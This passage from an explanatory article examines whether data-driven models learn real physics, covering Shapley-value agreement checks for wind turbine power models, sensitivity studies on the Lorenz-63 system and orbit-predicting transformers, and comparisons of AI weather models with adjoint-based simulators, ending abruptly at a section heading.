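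As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment on other turbines. The closest recent wind study, *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025), instead uses attributions to look for faults in the physics. It adds a physical model's prediction to a correction from a second model, which is trained to predict the physical model's errors, and calculates Shapley values for both models. Higher rotor speed raised the correction, which suggests that the physical model underestimates the effect of rotor speed. Higher outdoor temperature lowered the correction, as would be expected if the physical model didn't allow enough for warm air being thinner. These results could help engineers improve a physical model, but they do not show whether agreement with such a model predicts accuracy in a later year.

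## What a low score can mean

A low agreement score shows that a data-driven model and the baseline model use at least one feature differently, but not which of them is wrong. There are four possible causes:

- The model has learned a spurious pattern. If a wind sensor reads too low in cold weather, the turbine seems to produce more than the wind allows whenever the air is cold and dense. The model then gives density too much credit.
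- The model has learned a real effect that the baseline model leaves out. Ice on the blades reduces output in cold air, for example, and a model without a temperature input could attribute some of this loss to density.
- The baseline model is wrong about an effect that it does include, such as turbulence.
- The attributions are unstable. Models with nearly the same predictions can get different attributions, for instance after retraining.

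The first two causes can overlap. The loss from ice is real, but a model that wrongly attributes it to density will predict too little power in a cold, dry winter without ice.

### Differences between features

For the models trained on a full year of data, Letzgus and Müller report average correlations with the baseline model of 0.82 for density and 0.56 for turbulence. However, the individual values in the same table average 0.78 for density and 0.68 for turbulence. Agreement is lower for turbulence either way, plausibly for two reasons. Turbulence has little influence on prediction error, so a model can get it wrong and still predict well. The baseline model is also weakest for turbulence.

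The two versions of the study provide some evidence that the baseline model matters. They probably compared the same forests and networks with different baselines, and the table shows how the correlations changed.

| Model and turbine | Density: earlier, later | Turbulence: earlier, later |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, A | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.30, 0.51 |
| Small network, A | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.48 |
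| Large network, A | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.34 |
| Random forest, B | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| Small network, B | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| Large network, B | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.67, 0.83 |

Density agreement fell in all six cases, and turbulence agreement rose in five. If the models and records were the same, these changes came entirely from the baseline model. The turbulence correlation can therefore rise from 0.67 to 0.83 without any change in what the network has learned.

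However, the baseline model's corrections capture some real effects. In the earlier version, adding them to a plain power curve lowered the test error on all four turbines, by 12% on turbine A and 15 to 19% on the others. These figures combine the two corrections, so a good density correction could hide a poor turbulence correction.

### Differences between turbines

A model that has learned real effects missing from the baseline should both disagree with the baseline and predict better than it does. The next table compares prediction accuracy with agreement, both averaged over the five data-driven models. The agreement scores weight the three features equally.

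| Turbine | Baseline error (kW) | Data-driven error (kW) | Improvement (kW) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.5 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 37.2 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| C | 42.3 | 33.7 | 8.6 | 0.85 |
| D | 42.1 | 37.0 | 5.1 | 0.83 |

The models improve most on turbine A, where they agree least with the baseline, and improve least on turbine B, where they agree most. Turbines C and D do not fit this pattern, because the models both improve more and agree slightly better with the baseline on C than on D.

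Much of the improvement on turbine A may have little to do with density or turbulence, because the manufacturer's power curve may not suit that turbine. The forests and networks improve on the earlier baseline model, which was fitted to each turbine's own data, by an average of 8.0 kW on A and 7.3 kW on C. These improvements are nearly equal, although agreement with the later baseline is much lower on A.

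The improvements hold in a separate test year, so the models probably learned more than coincidences from the training year. But a sensor that misreads in cold weather would probably do so in both years, and a model that learned to compensate for the error would also beat the baseline.

In the earlier version of the study, the agreement scores for turbines A and B separated into two groups as the training periods got longer. Letzgus and Müller take this as a sign that the effects missing from the baseline model are concentrated in part of turbine A's year. That would fit a seasonal effect such as icing, but also a temporary fault or a change in the turbine's control settings. They leave open whether the networks' larger density effects reflect real seasonal effects or spurious correlations. The turbine's maintenance records might settle the question.

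### Differences between training runs

The ten small networks for turbine A had equal-weight scores from 0.49 to 0.87, although they shared the same training data and baseline model. An omitted effect or an error in the baseline could lower all ten scores, but could not by itself explain why they differ so much. The network that scored 0.87 also shows that a network can learn a strategy close to the baseline's from these data. Test errors hardly differed among the ten networks, so a low-scoring network had not necessarily found something useful that the others missed.

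Starting weights matter much less on other turbines. The small networks' scores range from 0.87 to 0.92 on B and from 0.86 to 0.91 on C, but from 0.69 to 0.85 on D. Scores for random forests, which average many trees, barely vary between runs on any turbine.

Starting weights can't explain every low score either. The two piecewise regressions have no starting weights, but their density correlations on turbine A are 0.85 for the linear version and 0.38 for the polynomial one. The polynomial version has the lower test error, 35.86 kW against 37.51 kW. It may capture a real density effect, or it may only fit the wind-speed curve better. Its attributions could also be unreliable, because polynomials can give extreme outputs for combinations of inputs that never occur, and the reference point may be such a combination.

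With three features, the modeller can compute Shapley values exactly, so repeating the calculation for the same network gives the same result. Two networks can therefore get different attributions only if their predictions differ on real records or on the artificial mixtures of actual and reference values. Comparing their outputs on both kinds of input shows where they differ.

Different types of model can also have different feature attributions when their predictions match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between classifiers that made the same prediction, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. Agreement was much lower between tree-based and linear models than between models of the same type. A feature's attribution in a linear model cannot depend on the values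 of other features, but in a tree-based model it can, because trees can learn interactions between features.

This result applies only partly to wind turbines, because the turbine models predict power in kilowatts instead of choosing a class. Two classifiers can both answer "high risk" when one puts the probability at 51% and the other at 99%, so their attributions can still differ a lot. Attributions have less room to differ when two models predict the same number of kilowatts. Piecewise linear regression had the highest average agreement of the five data-driven models, 0.89 with equal weights, even though the baseline model multiplies density by the cube of wind speed. It can approximate this interaction because it fits a separate formula in each wind-speed segment.

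Retraining with new starting weights is a good first test of stability. In tests on tabular data by Apicella and colleagues, changing only the starting weights gave overlap about as low as also changing the order of the data and which neurons were randomly switched off during training.

### Trying to raise the score on turbine A

Letzgus and Müller also tried to make the large network's strategy more physical on turbine A. In the final version of the experiment, the network with the lowest error, 34.36 kW, had an agreement score of 0.898. Other networks scored as high as 0.965, and some of the higher-scoring networks had less than 2% more error, or under 0.7 kW. These scores use the published weights, which favour wind speed, so an increase of 0.067 can reflect a larger change in the density correlation. A score of 0.965 requires a density correlation of at least 0.77, compared with an average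 of 0.51 for the unmodified large networks.

The earlier version tested four methods and reported equal-weight scores against the fitted baseline model:

| Model for turbine A | Agreement | Test error (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, unmodified | 0.58 | 34.50 |
| Small network, unmodified | 0.73 | 35.67 |
| Large network, stronger regularisation | 0.70 | 35.61 |
| Large network, stopped at its most physical point | 0.68 | 37.2 |
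| Large network, filtered training data | 0.78 | 35.56 |
| Baseline model plus a large network | 0.89 | 35.61 |

*Regularisation* here means adding a penalty for large weights to the training error, which makes the network's output smoother. It uses no physics, so any gain in agreement is a real change in what the network learns from the data. Stronger regularisation improved the correlation for density but worsened it for turbulence, probably because the effect of turbulence reverses near rated speed, which is hard for a very smooth model to reproduce. The regularised large network was no better than the unmodified small one.

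Early stopping was the least successful method. The modeller calculates the agreement score throughout training and keeps the version of the network with the highest score. This shortened training by more than 250 passes through the data on average, but raised the error by 8%.

The other two methods raise agreement partly by construction. Filtering removes every training record on which the baseline model's error exceeds a threshold. Letzgus and Müller tried thresholds of 100, 50, 25 and 10 kW, and stricter filters made the network more like the baseline in both strategy and error. To see why, suppose the baseline predicts 1,000 kW in certain conditions, but the turbine really averages 1,060 kW because of an effect that the baseline omits. If individual records scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 kW, the filters have these results:

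| Threshold (kW) | Records kept | Average output of kept records (kW) | Omitted effect still visible (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 1,060 | 60 |
| 100 | 87% | 1,052 | 52 |
| 50 | 39% | 1,026 | 26 |
| 25 | 15% | 1,009 | 9 |
| 10 | 5% | 1,002 | 2 |

The strictest filter removes nearly all evidence that the baseline is wrong, so a network trained on the remaining data will agree with the baseline. Filtering can still help when the removed records contain sensor faults, but the score rises whether or not they do, so a higher score doesn't show that the filter removed faults.

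The last method trains a network on the *residual*, the measured output minus the baseline model's prediction, and adds the network's output to the baseline's. Because the two models' Shapley values also add up, each attribution of the combined model contains the baseline's own attribution plus a correction. If the corrections for one feature have no correlation with the baseline's attributions, and their standard deviation is s times as large, the agreement for that feature is

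r = 1 / √(1 + s²)

With s = 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.89. The combined model would show high agreement even if the network had learned only noise, as long as the network's corrections were small. Regularising the network more strongly shrinks the corrections and pushes the score closer to 1.

In the earlier version, Letzgus and Müller call the strategies from these last two methods more reasonable "and therefore robust". But they compared the methods only on the ordinary test year, where every modified network had a higher error than the original. Their evidence that agreement predicts robustness comes from models that weren't trained to agree with the baseline, and the link may not hold for models that were.

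This is the practical reason to reject low scores but not to maximise the score. Filtering and residual training can bring a model as close to the baseline as the modeller likes, but the baseline has a much larger error. Between two models with similar test errors, Letzgus and Müller recommend the one that follows the physics more closely. Rejecting a model that had learned a real effect would usually add little error, since replacing the large network with the small one on turbine A adds only about 1.2 kW. They think how much further to favour the physics depends on how well the available data represent the conditions the turbine will face.

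### Finding the cause

Plotting each feature's attributions against wind speed, as Letzgus did in the two-turbine study, shows where two models disagree. A difference only around cut-in probably comes from the baseline's abrupt start-up. If all the data-driven models give density a larger effect across the whole rising part of the curve, even after retraining, the baseline may be too weak or may omit an effect. If the retrained networks' attributions scatter on both sides of the baseline's, the data have not determined the effect.

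Attributions can also focus on one part of a turbine's output. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) divides a prediction into ranges and attributes each range separately. With ranges of 500 kW, a prediction of 1,200 kW splits into 500, 500 and 200 kW. In a test on a turbine with a technical malfunction, this method explained the lost power more faithfully than ordinary attributions did. A modeller could use it to check whether the learned and physics-based models disagree about turbulence mainly near rated power, where turbulence has the largest effect.

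Another approach is to attribute the residual network on its own. This removes the baseline's large attributions and leaves only what the data-driven part adds. *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* applies the idea to four turbines at La Haute Borne in France, with about 700,000 ten-minute records. The physical part calculates power from wind speed, blade pitch and rotor speed. The residual network receives those three features and five more, including outdoor temperature and wind direction. Adding it reduced the RMSE from 30.58 to 24.48 kW, or by 20%. (The 37% improvement in the abstract refers to mean percentage error.)

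Wind speed, pitch and rotor speed each had an average absolute attribution of roughly 10 to 20 kW in the residual network. The physical part already uses all three, so it must be handling them imperfectly. Outdoor temperature, which the physical part doesn't use, also stood out.

Attributions show which feature affects a model's prediction, but not the physical mechanism behind the effect. The temperature effect could arise because warm air is thinner, but Gijón and colleagues, who built the hybrid model, think heat makes the conversion to electrical energy less efficient. A modeller could test the two explanations by adding measured density to the physical part and retraining the residual network. If temperature's attribution nearly disappeared, density would be the better explanation.

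Gijón and colleagues warn that their attributions do not establish causes. When they tried to replace the residual network with a sum of simple curves, one per feature, the sum predicted poorly because the features depend on one another. They also chose their test records at random from the same years as the training records, so a pattern specific to those years could look like a real effect. Records from a later year would be a better test.

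Replacing the baseline with a more detailed physical model can test it directly, as Letzgus and Müller suggest for future work. If a data-driven model's score rises when the baseline treats turbulence better, the old baseline probably caused the low score. If the score stays low, a spurious pattern or unstable attributions become more likely, though the new baseline could still omit the effect that matters.

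### Penalties on explanations

Researchers have also tried to correct a model's strategy during training. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed an early method that penalises a model's sensitivity to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. In *Interpretations are useful* (2020), Rieger, Singh and colleagues proposed penalising explanations that conflict with prior knowledge. Letzgus and Müller mention both methods as possible ways to get a better trade-off between error and agreement with the physics-based model, but they did not try them.

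The general form is

training loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement with prior knowledge

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a wind model, the second term could measure the difference between its Shapley values and the baseline's. That would make it another way of raising agreement by construction, and it would pass on any errors in the baseline's turbulence correction.

Later penalties reward different things. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) penalises Shapley values that are spread over many features or that vary between similar records. Neither penalty is based on physics, and the first could lead a wind model to ignore turbulence, because wind speed dominates the output. *PhysAttNet* (2026), a forecasting model for industrial and astronomical data, is trained with physical constraints. Its developers describe combining explanation penalties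 with such constraints as largely unexplored.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use a more selective penalty for image classifiers and for agents that click on screen elements. The penalty applies only when a region with high attribution lies outside the area that people have marked as relevant. They treat the marked areas as incomplete guidance and warn that attributions inside them do not prove that a model relies on the right evidence. They also checked their image classifiers with attribution methods they had not used in training, and agreement with the marked areas improved in most cases. A wind model trained to match the baseline's Shapley values would need a similar independent check, because its training would have optimised the same quantity that the agreement score measures.

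## Accuracy and physical agreement in a system with known equations

With a wind turbine, a low agreement score could always be due to an error in the baseline model. A simulated system rules this out because its equations are exact. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs and colleagues used such a system to test whether a neural network that forecasts well also responds to its inputs as the equations require.

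### The Lorenz-63 system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the system in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state. Roughly, x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, while y and z describe temperature differences within it. They change at these rates:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

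With these standard settings the system is chaotic, so two almost identical states eventually develop in completely different ways. Plotted over a long period, its states form two lobes that look like a butterfly's wings. The state circles within one lobe and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. A small change to a starting state within a lobe usually makes little difference to the near future, but in the corridor between the lobes, a small change in x or y can determine which lobe the state enters next.

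Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast x, y and z 0.25 time units (25 simulation steps) ahead. The data came from one run of 200,000 steps. On the held-out last fifth of the run, the network had an R² of 0.9999, so it accounted for 99.99% of the variation.

### Methods that answer different questions

The wind study used only Shapley values. The Lorenz study compared them with several other methods:

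- *Saliency* is the model's sensitivity to each input, with no further calculation.
- *Input×gradient* multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the input. This makes it an attribution with an implied reference point of zero.
- *Integrated gradients* follows a straight line from a chosen reference point to the actual input. It averages the sensitivity to each feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the change in that feature. The results have the completeness property.
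- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the network's prediction and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the prediction among the neurons that fed into it.

The wind-power formula from earlier, f = ρv³, shows how much the choice matters. With a density of 1.2 and a wind speed of 10, the output is 1,200. The methods that need a reference point use zero here.

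| Method | Density | Wind speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1,000 | 360 | Not meaningful |
| Input×gradient | 1,200 | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| Integrated gradients | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Shapley values | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

Saliency is higher for density than for wind speed because a one-unit change in density is very large, about equal to the density of the air itself. With input×gradient, the attribution for wind speed is three times that for density, but the total is four times the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both add up to 1,200 but divide it differently between the two inputs. They are closer with a more ordinary reference point, a density of 1.1 and a wind speed of 4, where the attribution for density is 40.6 with integrated gradients and 53.2 with Shapley values.

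LRP is not in the table because it depends on the layers of a network, and a formula has none. LRP also has several rules. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +6 and −2 from two inputs, and LRP passes the total of 4 back to them. The basic rule returns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second. The *epsilon rule* does nearly the same but adds a small number to the denominator, which prevents extreme values when contributions almost cancel. The *alpha-1-beta-0 rule* counts only positive contributions, so the first input gets all 4 units and the second gets none. The *gamma rule* gives values between those of the basic and alpha-1-beta-0 rules. If it doubles the weight of positive contributions, the inputs get 4.8 and −0.8.

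Ignoring negative contributions can make sense in classification, where the user wants to see the evidence for a class. In a forecast of temperature or power, an input that lowers the output is as important as one that raises it.

### Explanations calculated from the equations

The equations let us calculate what each kind of explanation should be for the true system. At any state, they give the sensitivity of each rate of change to each variable. For example, dy/dt changes by 28 − z per unit of x, −1 per unit of y and −x per unit of z. Combining these sensitivities over the 25 simulation steps gives a table of nine numbers, one for the effect of each input on each forecast variable. Weather forecasters call this calculation a *tangent-linear model*.

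Higgs and colleagues turned these sensitivities into three reference explanations:

| Reference explanation | Methods it matches |
|---|---|
| The sensitivities themselves | Saliency |
| Each sensitivity multiplied by its input | Input×gradient and LRP |
| Sensitivities accumulated along a line from a reference point | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |

None of the three uses the trained network, so a fault in the network cannot affect them. Only the plain sensitivities are an established tool in weather science. The researchers believe the other two are new, and they present each one as a standard only for the methods it matches.

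They compared the network's explanations with the references at 500 states, using four measures:

- *Sign agreement* is the share of values with the same sign in both. It leaves out the smallest quarter of the reference values, where the sign may be numerical noise.
- *Dominant-variable accuracy* is how often both have the same input as the most important one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
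- *Rank correlation* compares the order of importance of the three inputs at each state, then averages over the states.
- *Magnitude correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the sizes of all the values, ignoring their signs.

Magnitude correlations with the matching reference were 0.86 to 0.99 for every method except LRP with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. They fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference was mismatched. These low correlations come from comparing one kind of explanation with another. The network was the same throughout, so they are not evidence that it had learned anything wrong.

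Sign agreement was much less affected, at 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 with a mismatched one. Higgs and colleagues point out that all three references share the signs of the sensitivities, because the equations determine them. But even the lower range is less impressive than it looks, because the signs would match in about two thirds of cases whatever the network had learned. Multiplying a sensitivity by its input reverses the sign only when the input is negative, and in the Lorenz system's original units, x and y are negative about half the time and z never is.

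The modeller must therefore use the same method to explain both models in the wind check. Comparing a network's saliency with the baseline model's Shapley values could give a low score even if the network had learned the physics perfectly. Methods from the same family can also disagree. Input×gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma versions of LRP, but only 0.68 with the alpha-1-beta-0 version. Letzgus and Müller avoid the problem by using exact Shapley values for both models.

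### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

Even with matching references, agreement varied across the butterfly. It was often worst in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts tended to be most accurate.

Higgs and colleagues measured stability by how unevenly the system stretches a small cloud of neighbouring states during the forecast, dividing the largest stretching factor by the smallest. The ratio is high in the corridor between the lobes, where the cloud spreads in one direction and flattens in the others. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error rose with the ratio, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

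A network can forecast well in a stable region with badly wrong sensitivities because errors there do not grow. In this invented example, x and y are always close together, and the network has swapped their effects:

| Region | State (x, y) | True rule | Network's rule | True result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8, 8.1 | 0.9x + 0.1y | 0.1x + 0.9y | 8.01 | 8.09 |
| Unstable | 1, 1.1 | 9x − 8y | −8x + 9y | 0.2 | 1.9 |

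In the stable region, the swap causes an error of only 0.08, or 1% of the result, so training does little to correct it. In the unstable region, the same swap causes an error of 1.7, so training pushes the model strongly toward the right sensitivities. Forecasts there are still less accurate because any small error grows.

The study's measure of disagreement may exaggerate the difference. It compares the pattern of the nine values but not their overall size, so a given error counts for more when the true values are small. For example, if the true sensitivities are 10 and 1 and the network's are 9.5 and 1.5, each is off by 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.002. If the true sensitivities are 1 and 0.5 and the network's are 0.5 and 1, the errors are the same size, but the disagreement is 0.2.

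Sensitivities tend to be smaller in the stable regions. Any small cloud of states shrinks to about 3.3% of its volume in 0.25 time units, wherever it starts, but the amount it stretches in its longest direction varies. Where it stretches less, the largest sensitivities are smaller. Some of the poor agreement in the lobes could therefore come from errors of ordinary size in small sensitivities. Comparing the absolute errors would show how much.

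Wind turbines have a similar region well above rated speed, where output is steady and a model can predict it accurately regardless of what it has learned about air density. Low error there is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the physics.

### Why this does not contradict the wind study

In the wind study, models that agreed better with the physics tended to have lower errors. In the Lorenz study, the regions with better agreement tended to have higher errors. Both can be true, because Letzgus and Müller compared many models with one another, while the Lorenz study compared different regions for one network. These invented figures show both patterns at once:

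| Network | Region | Agreement | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stable | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| First | Unstable | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | Stable | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second | Unstable | 0.8 | 0.9 |

For each network, error is higher in the region with better agreement. In each region, the network with better agreement has the lower error.

The test conditions also differed. The wind models were trained on a few weeks or months of data and had to predict a full year, whereas the Lorenz network was tested on states from the same butterfly-shaped attractor as its training data. The Lorenz result shows that high accuracy in familiar conditions is weak evidence of correct physics, which supports checking the physics separately. The experiment did not test whether physical agreement predicts performance in new conditions. Researchers could study this by training many networks on part of the attractor,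 such as one lobe, and testing them on the rest.

### When wrong sensitivities start to matter

Errors in sensitivity can become important when a network runs for a long time, using each forecast as the input for the next. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained some networks on the Lorenz system only to match the next state, and others with an added penalty for incorrect sensitivities.

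Networks in both groups were accurate over a single short step. In one example from the first group, the average error in the rates of change was below 5%. But the groups behaved very differently over long runs. The table uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the states the networks visited with those of the true system. This distance is the average needed to move one set of states onto the other. The table also gives the combined error in the *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink.

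| Type of network | Training | Distance from true states | Error in growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | States only | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | States and sensitivities | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual network | States only | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual network | States and sensitivities | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | States only | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier neural operator | States and sensitivities | 1.31 | 0.05 |

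The residual network trained on states alone visited roughly the right states, but its growth rates were badly wrong. Most of the error was in the rate at which differences shrink. Park and colleagues found that such networks came reasonably close to the true rate of 0.9 in the direction in which differences grow, which fits the finding that networks learn the sensitivities that affect their forecasts most.

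The sensitivity penalty resembles the explanation penalties proposed for wind models, but its target comes from the exact equations, so the network cannot inherit a baseline model's mistakes.

Correct sensitivities at the training states may still not be enough. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) also trained networks on single steps of the Lorenz system. A network that learned only from states left the butterfly-shaped attractor and reached values of x and y around 1,000. Every network that also learned from sensitivities, directly or indirectly, stayed in bounds. The best of these also had a single-step squared error 126 times smaller than that of the state-only network, so here better sensitivities went with better short forecasts.

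Some networks also learned how the sensitivities change from state to state. In four of five repetitions of the training, networks that learned this only at the training states still produced occasional runs with wildly wrong growth rates. Kang and colleagues saw no such failures in 5,000 runs when they instead matched sensitivities at randomly shifted states covering the neighbourhood of the training data.

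They then tried a larger weather-like system with 396 variables and increased the external forcing beyond its training range. Networks trained to match sensitivities alone developed unrealistically large swings, while those that had also learned how sensitivities change kept an accurate range of states. This test is closer to using a wind model in a new season, and it suggests that agreement on the available records gives only limited assurance that a model will work in new conditions.

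### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion provides another case where the physics is known. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions in the seventeenth century by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned from 10 million sequences of positions in simulated solar systems. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it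 was.

Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little training on a new task and examined its predictions for the rest of the data, instead of calculating attributions. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should learn forces easily. The researchers first trained the network on 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system. It predicted the remaining 99% poorly.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

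The control was a simple method that averages the forces in the two most similar known cases. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The task was therefore possible for a model with the right information.

However, the control had an advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so no network could work out the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. The network also failed their test on our own solar system, where the masses didn't matter because they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

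*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network's coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

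The decisive factor was then how many past positions the network could use. With only two, it has to work out the acceleration, because over a short interval Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the force from the network's internal activity. When the network received two past positions, the R² was about 0.999. When it received 100, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the same technique recovered the dimensions of the orbital ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network given 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Its forecasts were also more accurate, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

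These results come from a simpler problem than the original one, because all the planets orbit the same central mass and the force depends only on position. A linear fit also shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. Still, the experiment shows how a low score could mislead even when the baseline model is exactly right. A check based on Newton's forces would probably favour the network that forecasts less accurately, although Kepler's ellipses are also correct physics.

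## Comparing AI weather models with physical weather simulators

Computing one set of exact Shapley values for a turbine model with three features takes only eight model outputs, but AI weather models have far more inputs. The Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a network that forecasts global weather six hours ahead, takes in 73 maps of quantities such as wind, temperature and humidity. Each map has about a million grid points, which makes roughly 76 million inputs in total. Even if each whole map counted as one feature, exact Shapley values for a single forecast would require 2⁷³ outputs, or about 9 billion trillion.

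A weather simulator is also much larger than a simple physics-based model. It solves the equations of motion for air on a three-dimensional grid and adds approximate formulas for anything too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. Researchers therefore usually compare sensitivities instead of attributions.

### Adjoint models

One way to measure a sensitivity is to change one input slightly and rerun the forecast. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, points out that this shows only the effect of that particular change. A different change of the same size in the same area could have a very different effect. Testing every input of SFNO separately would take 76 million forecasts.

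An *adjoint model* finds the sensitivity of one output to every input in a single backward calculation. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in a row from west to east, and the wind blows from the west. In each time step, a town's new temperature is 80% of its western neighbour's plus 20% of its own. To find what determines the temperature at C after two steps, the calculation starts at the end and works back:

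| Time | Sensitivity to A | Sensitivity to B | Sensitivity to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Start | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The value for B at the start is the sum of two routes. Warm air can stay at B and then move to C (0.2 × 0.8), or move to C and then stay there (0.8 × 0.2). Most of the sensitivity is upwind at A, where one extra degree at the start makes C 0.64 degrees warmer at the end.

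With more variables, the sensitivities of each step form a matrix M. The tangent-linear model used for the Lorenz system multiplies by these matrices going forward in time. The adjoint multiplies by their transposes, with rows and columns swapped, going backward:

g_start = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_nᵀ g_end

Here g_end contains the sensitivities of the chosen output to the final state, and g_start contains its sensitivities to the initial state. Finding the sensitivities of a different output requires another backward calculation.

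Neural network training already uses this method. *Backpropagation* works backward through a network's layers to find how sensitive the prediction error is to each weight. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) explains that holding the weights fixed and continuing back to the inputs gives the same quantity as an adjoint model. For a 36-hour forecast, SFNO runs six times, with each output becoming the next input, and backpropagation goes through the six runs in reverse. This takes minutes on a single processor.

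An adjoint for a physical simulator usually requires specialised code, and processes such as cloud formation are hard to include. Errico noted in 1997 that most adjoints approximated some of these processes or left them out. An adjoint may therefore only approximate the simulator's sensitivities, whereas backpropagation computes the network's exactly. Both sets of sensitivities describe small changes around one particular forecast and become less reliable for larger changes.

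### The moisture behind cyclone Xynthia

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared SFNO's sensitivities for this storm with those from the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional weather simulator. The output was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours ahead.

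In both models, the main cause of the storm's growth was a narrow filament of moisture inside an *atmospheric river*, a long band of moist air from the tropics. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the wind. The two models also had a similar S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the north–south wind off Portugal.

The researchers then changed SFNO's initial state in the direction of its sensitivities, by amounts similar to ordinary measurement error. The wind's kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², compared with peak values above 200 m²/s² in the original forecast. Applying the changes with the opposite sign lowered the kinetic energy by about as much, and applying them 20° further west barely affected it. COAMPS had shown a comparable response.

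Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison "purely qualitative" because the two calculations differ in several ways:

| | SFNO | COAMPS |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weather | ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather | A US global forecasting system |
| Moisture variables | Relative humidity and total water vapour | Specific humidity |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 45 km, with a 15 km grid inside |
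| Kinetic energy | Horizontal wind only | Includes vertical wind |

Some of SFNO's sensitivities looked wrong. Its forecast of wind near the surface depended on conditions in the upper atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. SFNO was also most sensitive to *geopotential*, which describes the height of a pressure level. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, so it has no matching input. Because geopotential overlaps with those variables, SFNO's reliance on each input may be partly arbitrary, as with a model that receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

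SFNO's training data included Xynthia, though the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples. One storm is also too few to establish how often the two kinds of model agree. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.7 between machine-learning and physical sensitivities in more than 100 cases. The presentation does not explain how the correlation was calculated. If it is an ordinary correlation across grid points, 0.7 means that the physical sensitivities account for about half of the variation in the network's sensitivities.

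### GraphCast and NeuralGCM over six hours

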